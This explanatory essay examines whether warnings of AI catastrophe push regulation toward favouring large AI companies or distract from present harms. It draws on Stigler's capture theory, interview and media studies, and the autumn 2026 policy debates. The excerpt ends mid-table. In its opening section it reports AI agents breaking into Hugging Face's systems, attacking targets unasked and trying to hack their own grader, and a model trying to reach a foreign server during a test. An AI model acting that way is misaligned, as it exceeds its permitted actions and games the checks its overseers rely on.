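# How public warnings of AI catastrophe affect regulation and market concentration

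## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have warned the public that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Many warn of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Some warn of existential risk, the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The warnings have led to a second argument about how they affect the rules governments write and the number and size of the companies able to compete in AI.

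Some critics say the warnings lead governments towards rules that only the largest companies can afford. Others object that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already causes. Defenders reply that the danger is real and that the rules they ask for apply first to the largest companies. Some scholars are mainly concerned with who decides what counts as a risk and who may object. Whether the warnings are true does not settle the dispute, because a company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rule it proposes.

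### One event under three descriptions

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out, and with them a cause, a culprit and a remedy. It does not require false statements. An event in July 2026 shows how framing works.

That month AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, described the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By his account the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, just as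 misaligned (as far from what its developers intended), could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He blames the speed of AI progress, which he wants to slow, and expressly rejects the view that the attack was one company's failure.

Others took the same summer's incidents as a sign that AI might cause human extinction. A coalition wrote in a letter to the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Yet most of the letter concerns negligence. The signatories accuse AI companies of breaking the public trust, releasing products that endanger users and not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If the problem is careless companies, the remedy is binding government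 standards and mandatory outside audits, as in other industries.

In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about AI-enabled attacks as a national security problem. They said that AI was making software weaknesses easier to find and exploit and that the country's defences were not keeping pace, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Their examples included flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server in China during a test. The news report included the Hugging Face attack as background to their letter. Seen as a national security problem, the break-in is one more intrusion that better defences should have stopped. The senators asked for security standards for autonomous agents and faster development and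 deployment of defensive AI tools.

All three descriptions can be accurate at once, but their remedies are in tension. Amodei wants developers to slow down, while the senators want at least one kind of AI built sooner.

A name can also frame an issue. President Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, and American officials now speak of adopting "SI" in key sectors. Among researchers and campaigners, "superintelligence" means a system that far surpasses human abilities, which many of them want to delay or forbid.

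### The three camps

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, divides the speakers in the debate into doomsayers, who talk about safety; reformers, who talk about ethics or integrity; and warriors, who talk about security and competitiveness. The labels are unfriendly, and the essay openly sides with the reformers. The division below is similar, but it widens the "warriors" to include everyone whose chief demand is faster development.

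**Those who warn of catastrophe** include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. They argue that AI may soon exceed human abilities and escape human control. They disagree sharply about the remedy. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, co-founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. He thinks it should resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China.

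**Those who want faster development** argue that if AI will cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay harms people too. An essay in the British magazine Prospect describes their view as a duty to future generations to speed up research. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" condemns talk of trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management as a wish for "more suffering and death". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side. He expects that if the government tested models before release, they would wait in a queue while China won the race.

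**Those who put present harms first** are concerned with the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and job loss. The *Three Factions* essay mentions policing that falls hardest on people of colour, software that ranks women's résumés lower, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Researchers such as Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Timnit Gebru raised many of these concerns well before ChatGPT. This camp cares most about who owns an AI system, who has to live under its decisions and who can challenge them.

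Among recent works, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the fullest academic statement of this view. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research for articles on AI and existential risk, found 233, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic articles. Many of the 81 made bold claims with little support, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They ran the search in September 2024, so the review is evidence about the scholarly literature up to then and cannot count against arguments based on how agents behaved in 2026.

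Many people belong to more than one camp. Organisations founded to prevent extinction signed the coalition's letter to the Senate alongside Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which usually work on consumer protection and children's use of media. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, wrote in September 2026 that he believes AI could be dangerous, but most of his essay was about the motives of the executives who warn about it.

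### From the pause letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, opened the public campaign in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, by calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It asked whether humanity should risk losing "control of our civilization". In May the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by scientists and company heads, that urged the world's leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating that warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues record. Amodei, whose company was then two years old, has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the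 dangers of stronger ones.

The replies came quickly, and many concerned China. In 2023 the *Three Factions* essay was already describing technology executives who warned Washington of a race with Beijing while investing in defence. In 2025, after Trump's return to office, people with similar views were advising the president. Sacks said on a podcast that May that Amodei had a habit of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines, and in October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public interest. Bareis and colleagues see the period differently, arguing that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's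 manifesto or with what Sacks, Trump's own adviser, said.

The warnings returned in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, when employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now carries 1,386 names. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

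September was the busiest month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", an act that put AI safety in the spotlight, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point*. Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators, embedded in their offices, the access of an employee
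- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult
- democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, both fierce competitors of Amodei, agreed with him within a day. Kinzinger found the speed suspicious. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, objected that merely slowing down would not avert disaster, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*.

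Trump turned them down two days after the essay appeared. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the only safeguard the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). In contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Six days later, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

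The argument continued in the autumn. In October campaigners launched Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced in *AISN #83*. In November Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) quotes him alongside the news that Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November.

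On 30 November Anthropic's Amodei outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a managed pace for the most capable models. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman asked all leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

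Two days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic as halting the development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control. But the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, describes the same decision as a six-week delay to one stage of training and includes Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted it.

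### From a warning to a market

The claim that warnings change the AI market holds only if four things happen. First, a warning must reach the public and raise concern. Second, that concern must put AI on legislators' agenda. Third, the way the warning presents AI must influence what kind of rule they write. Fourth, that rule must make it easier or harder for companies to enter the market and stay in it.

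Each link in this chain can fail. Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports that Sanders cited polls in which 81% of Americans said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI and 70% opposed data centres in their communities. Kinzinger blames much of the anger about data centres on the executives' frightening predictions, but he offers no evidence, and people may object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to extinction. The Hugging Face attack gave the warnings new force and was also alarming in its own right, so a rise in concern after July 2026 could come from the attack, from what people said about it, or from both. Even when a warning dominates the news, the president may not want new rules, as Trump's response in September shows.

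Fear of AI catastrophe can put regulation on the political agenda, but the same fear supports very different laws. A ban on superintelligence would stop the leading developers from building what they are racing to build. A requirement to use evaluators could burden a small company more than a large one, unless the law exempts small companies. An agreement among today's leaders on the pace of progress might protect their lead or give slower rivals time to catch up.

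Warnings could also affect market concentration more directly, through investors. Saying that a technology could end human work or human life implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Kinzinger thinks such predictions convince investors that they can't risk staying out. If so, warnings would bring money to the companies that give them, and the market could become more concentrated even if governments did nothing.

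Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors reward warnings. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and investors pushed the price 17% above the offer on the first day of trading. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, but his essay may not have been the cause. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and that index funds had to buy the stock on 30 November because it was joining a set of global indexes. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to hurt the company seriously.

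Market concentration, at the end of the chain, is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when a big firm takes customers from a small one. Take an invented market of four AI companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. A new safety rule could move the figure either way:

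| Case | Shares (%) | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| The smallest firm cannot afford the rule and leaves; the others divide its customers in proportion to their size | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | 3,580 | 2.8 |
| The rule binds only the largest firm, which loses 10 points to the smallest | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 | 3.8 |

The result depends on what one counts as the market. Shares of revenue can differ a good deal from shares of use, because a free open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may have many users and hardly any revenue. The index can also rise for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the cost of chips. To attribute a change in concentration to a safety law, one would need to estimate how the market would have developed without the law.

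## The case that the warnings protect the largest AI companies

Established firms sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Many critics of the AI warnings think this explains why the heads of AI companies ask governments for rules. These critics argue that a public that fears catastrophe will accept licences, audits and limits on open models, all of which the largest companies can handle more easily than small ones.

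### Why a company might want rules

The economist George Stigler gave this idea its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their advantage, contrary to the common belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they cover, but considered them exceptions.

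Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state:

- money
- control over the entry of new rivals
- action against substitute products (butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine)
- help with fixing prices.

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. If the state limits entry instead, the existing firms keep the gain. He pointed to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had also fallen for decades, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

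Stigler also tested whether rules with a public purpose follow private interests. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Trucks can damage roads, and they were also taking freight from the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where trucks threatened railways less because the railways carried goods over long distances. For four-wheeled trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states. Both the quality of the roads and the interests of the railways mattered, so a rule can have a real public purpose and still serve an industry.

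On this theory, voters put up with such rules because they are badly organised. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson: a compact group of producers can act together more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers. Another writer in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the theory, beginning with Stigler's habit of claiming too much. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although readers now associate him with it.

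Bruce Yandle, another economist, added moral campaigners to Stigler's account. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that support bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. The two groups do not have to conspire, and a company may share the campaigners' concerns and still profit from the rule.

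The profit comes from what economists call raising rivals' costs. A rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off if it costs competitors more. For example, a hypothetical $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million in annual revenue 50%. The smaller company may leave the market or never enter it, and the larger one can then win its customers or charge more.

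### How fear of catastrophe could help

The law often deals with a dangerous product after it has hurt someone, when the victim sues and the manufacturer pays. Lawsuits are little use against a catastrophe, because the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed anything the manufacturer owns. People who expect a catastrophe therefore have good reason to want checks before release, such as licences, audits and embedded evaluators. These checks cost money and take time. A licensing requirement also lets officials keep a company out of the market altogether, which is the kind of control Stigler expected industries to seek.

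Officials then have to decide what to check. Few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most capable models, so officials may have to ask those companies what a dangerous model looks like and how to test for it. R Street argues that companies can use this advantage to influence how the law defines its categories, so that the costs fall on other firms. Large companies have also already paid for lobbyists and know the legislators, while people who have not yet founded a company have no lobbyists.

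A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so publishing one that could help someone kill millions of people looks reckless. But open models are also a cheap substitute for the services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so restricting them would help those companies. A writer for the newsletter The Dossier thinks the campaigners who want to stop AI and the companies that want to manage it share a hostility to open models. The writer accepts that most of them are sincere, but expects them to create a class of permanent gatekeepers, partly because almost anything can be called "safety".

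Critics also worry about Amodei's proposal that companies agree to limit the rate of progress. Such a deal would not fix prices, but it could spare the leading companies some of the expense of competing with one another. It may need the government's support, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Stigler thought firms often need the state's help to keep prices up, because private agreements are hard to maintain.

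In all these cases, fear of catastrophe gives politicians a respectable reason to support a rule that might otherwise look like a favour to big business. R Street thinks this makes a public outcry less likely.

Stigler's own evidence also gives a reason to doubt that regulation protects the largest companies. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence when decisions are political than they would have in an unregulated market. By the same reasoning, legislators may exempt small AI developers from a safety rule or put most of the burden on the largest.

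### Critics from opposite political sides

R Street starts by arguing that the generative AI market is competitive. It says quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023, the lead has passed between five or six companies, and another ten are close behind. The leading firms have to keep spending to retain customers, so they would benefit from a rule that slowed their rivals. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that any company has acted on it. The same figures suggest that the first years of warnings did little to keep competitors out.

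In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (The American Conservative, 2026), the conservative columnist Ann Coulter recalls that established airlines predicted crashes if the government let in competitors, and that taxi drivers said Uber would endanger passengers. Her closest parallel to AI is Philip Morris, which had half of the American cigarette market and lobbied for a law that banned free samples, billboards and branded merchandise, all ways a newcomer might have become known. Coulter also argues that supporters of AI rules contradict themselves when they distrust AI companies that promise to regulate themselves but trust those companies when they ask for regulation.

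The tobacco example supports her argument less than it seems to. Cigarettes kill people, so a ban on free samples could protect both public health and Philip Morris.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the free-market case from a legal perspective. He describes a cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that the resulting laws entrench incumbents because a few companies gain a lot from them, while everyone else bears a small part of the cost and has little reason to fight them.

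Matt Stoller, a writer who campaigns against monopolies, is just as suspicious of the companies. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". He wrote the essay in September, shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown. At the time Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Stoller thought the AI companies were probably unprofitable. They also faced fierce competition from one another and from cheaper Chinese open models. He still accepts that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened.

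After Amodei's proposal, the news site The Lever republished Stoller's essay, and the site's editors added that the companies "are still asking to set the rules". That objection applies regardless of how likely a catastrophe is.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who wrote the 2023 essay on the three factions, proposed a publicly run alternative to commercial AI, like a public option in health care. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go further and call for an openly anti-capitalist policy, with democratic control of technological infrastructure.

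These critics agree that large companies bend rules to their own advantage, but they want opposite things from the state. Dickinson would rely on existing general laws, such as those on fraud and compensation for harm. R Street prefers private governance, in which insurers, rating firms and voluntary standards bodies set the terms and lose customers if they do the job badly. Critics who see private power as the main problem want more public control over AI companies, through public ownership if necessary.

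Both approaches are vulnerable to capture. A new agency or a public AI developer would be a target for lobbyists, as Stigler would have predicted. But private auditors may depend on the companies they examine, and large companies can afford to send more people than anyone else to a standards body's meetings. Dickinson's reliance on existing law has a different weakness, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late.

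### What researchers have found

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The reference site Longterm Wiki summarises his reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few firms hold most of the power. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies, and high stakes make it hard for legislators to vote against anything called a safeguard. Metcalf warns about what could happen, and two other groups of researchers have collected evidence about what companies do.

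For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts, most of them in the United States, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

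| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that influence what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only favourable examples | 9 |
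| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for candidates, invitations to speak | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The experts described an influential industry. Wei and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. But most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and most feared weak regulation or none. They mentioned attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which stricter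 duties apply.

Only three experts talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said AI companies were not yet seeking this kind of protection because they had not made their products commercially successful. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

Experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel, and it frequently meant arguing against regulation. Companies told policymakers that the United States had to beat China, or that safety rules would hold back innovation. Some executives also used their authority as insiders to calm fears. According to one expert, opponents of regulation said that the people who build AI understand it and are not worried.

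Some of the interviews fit the critics' case better. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little to change while their competitors had to catch up, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Another expert was concerned that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, had in effect set the agenda for regulation.

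Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the interviews took place almost three years ago, when the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Since then, Anthropic's stock market listing has weakened one of the doubts about competition, because it suggests that the leading companies now have a valuable position to protect.

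Birhane, Angius and colleagues, from Trinity College Dublin and several other institutions, analysed 100 news articles rather than interviews in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They drew 25 at random from a collection of news about AI regulation compiled by experts. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

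Two researchers read each article separately and looked for 27 tactics that can lead to capture, such as lobbying, private meetings with officials and disregard for existing laws. At first they marked exactly the same tactics in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed each difference and left out any tactic they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. These are reports of tactics, and many may have had no effect on any rule.

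Birhane and colleagues also recorded the narratives that people used to justify these tactics, which they found in 49 of the articles. The most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape (15%) and appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in a race. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12%. None of the narratives they describe is a warning of catastrophe. Their list of tactics includes playing down the risks of AI, but also "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it.

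In the Reuters sample, companies and the officials who sided with them mostly said that rules were a burden. This counts against the view that the industry captures regulators mainly through fear of catastrophe, because journalists had plenty of warnings to report at the time. The sample covers the months around the British summit of November 2023, which was about the dangers of the most advanced AI.

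Birhane and colleagues counted how often an argument appeared in the news, which is weak evidence of how well it worked, and they do not claim that any narrative caused any rule. Researchers looking for corporate resistance to regulation may also miss a company that captures policy by asking for regulation. The sample ends more than a year before the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of September 2026, so the balance of arguments could have changed since then.

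Still, both studies suggest that the AI industry has tried harder to weaken rules than to make them strict, though one company could do both. R Street thinks some firms take part in writing rules because they expect harsher ones if they stay away. But to show that the warnings protect incumbents, critics need evidence that a company's warnings helped bring about a rule and that the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company.

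Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including some from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A firm that invests in AI start-ups would benefit if legislators saw every safety rule as a trick by larger competitors. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz helped form a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They also name Greg Brockman of OpenAI as a founder of the fund. In November 2026, Brockman asked for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

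### When a rule that helps incumbents is capture

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a policy outcome is regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials thought up by themselves and good rules that companies lobbied for. A licence that large AI companies could afford and small ones could not would help incumbents, but it would be capture only if it met both conditions.

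Drug testing rules are a useful comparison because they protect patients but also reduce competition. Thalidomide, a drug that companies sold without adequate testing, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths, and the disaster led governments to reform drug safety, as Birhane and colleagues recall. Yet proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators, as the economist Sam Peltzman points out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He says much the same about the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer and led many smaller banks to leave the market. Anyone who calls drug testing rules regulatory capture has to show that the protection does not justify the lost competition, or that the companies made that loss greater than it had to be.

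A critic's case against an AI rule would be strong if legislators rejected a cheaper way to get the same protection, such as paying for small developers' audits, because a large company asked them to. It would be weak if the costly part of the rule was also what stopped dangerous models from reaching the public.

People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but beyond that some experts named innovation or competitiveness and others named the empowerment of communities. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see almost no benefit in an expensive licence, while someone who thinks it is likely may accept a more concentrated market as the smaller harm. Critics therefore cannot show that a safety rule is regulatory capture without judging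 how great the danger is.

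## The case that the warnings hide present harms and sell the product

Other critics worry more about what the warnings lead people to believe and overlook than about the cost of new rules. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who talk of extinction present their own work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment. He adds that this fantasy distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the protest group Pull The Plug, calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

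Writers on this side often combine three claims that need different evidence:

- The warnings take attention away from present harms. This is the distraction hypothesis.
- The warnings advertise the product, because anything that could end the world must be powerful.
- The warnings present AI as an agent acting by itself, which hides the people who build and deploy it.

Each claim could be true without the others. A warning might reduce news coverage of biased software even if it frightens customers away, or it might attract investors without distracting anyone from bias. A scientist with nothing to sell can describe an AI system as though nobody had built it.

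### Attention to distant dangers

The distraction hypothesis starts from the fact that attention is limited. Bareis and colleagues argue that when politicians and the public focus on one possible future, they have less attention for other futures and for present problems. They think dramatic language can help if it draws attention to something important, but can do harm if it distracts from it. They conclude that most of the AI catastrophe scenarios they reviewed are what the historian David Brock calls "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we actually have.

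AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has published a historical version of the argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists had linked smoking to disease, and the executives feared regulation. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies are doing something new by talking about much greater harm that their products might do later, instead of casting doubt on the harm the products do now. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

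Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events. Before 2023, he says, official American and European documents on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. Politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The open letters followed in 2023. That September, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

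This sequence fits the distraction hypothesis, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons. Birhane and colleagues found that in this period companies and their allies in government mostly complained about red tape and lost innovation. Kayser-Bril also has no direct evidence of what the executives intended. He thinks they probably noticed how well the story worked, rather than agreeing on it in secret.

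His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why some people might rank distant dangers above present ones on principle. They take long-term risks seriously themselves. Their target is longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a thousand trillion people could live in the future and that a research project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is

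1,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 1,000,000 lives

Few laws against biased software could save as many lives. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such calculations are opinions collected from experts, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips. They also think that dignity and basic rights do not belong in the calculation. They argue that a person who accepts the arithmetic can never treat a present harm as comparably important, so the two sides cannot really negotiate.

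Many of the recent warnings do not depend on concern for future generations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of more than 800 million lives, so somebody who believes the figure does not need longtermism to treat the danger as urgent. Jones complains, however, that journalists seldom ask where the 10% comes from.

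Müller and Spielkamp also say that distant risks are convenient for companies because they do not threaten profits. Business continues as long as AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it does not. This is a good argument against a company that only talks about the danger. It is weaker against one that delays its next model, although Anthropic's delay was short.

### What the research on existential risk leaves out

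Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles to look for the same neglect in academic writing. They searched for AI paired with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or for rogue or uncontrollable AI. After a first check, mostly of abstracts, 110 articles remained, and the team dropped 29 more after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81, using a shared list of questions.

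Almost all the articles left out the infrastructure, ownership and politics of the world in which dangerous AI would appear, and treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Among the few exceptions, one author argued that AI would run into physical limits, such as the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller. Another compared uncontrollable AI to the corporate economy, which he thought already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

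An author who leaves out chips and data centres also leaves out some of the places where a government could intervene. Without discussing ownership, an author cannot ask who should pay for the damage.

Still, the review is only indirect evidence of distraction. Bareis and colleagues selected articles that were mainly about existential risk, so it is unsurprising that few dealt with the business of AI. They also note that critical authors seem to publish outside the two databases. Showing distraction would require evidence that researchers, editors or funders would otherwise have devoted more time, space or money to present harms.

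### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most systematic reply. They collected the distraction argument from editorials, blogs and interviews and restated it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table, and the second is that if it does, it distracts from the harm AI does today. They then asked whether each effect exists, whether the warnings cause it and whether it would distract anyone.

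| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Do the warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; money can go to both kinds of problem |
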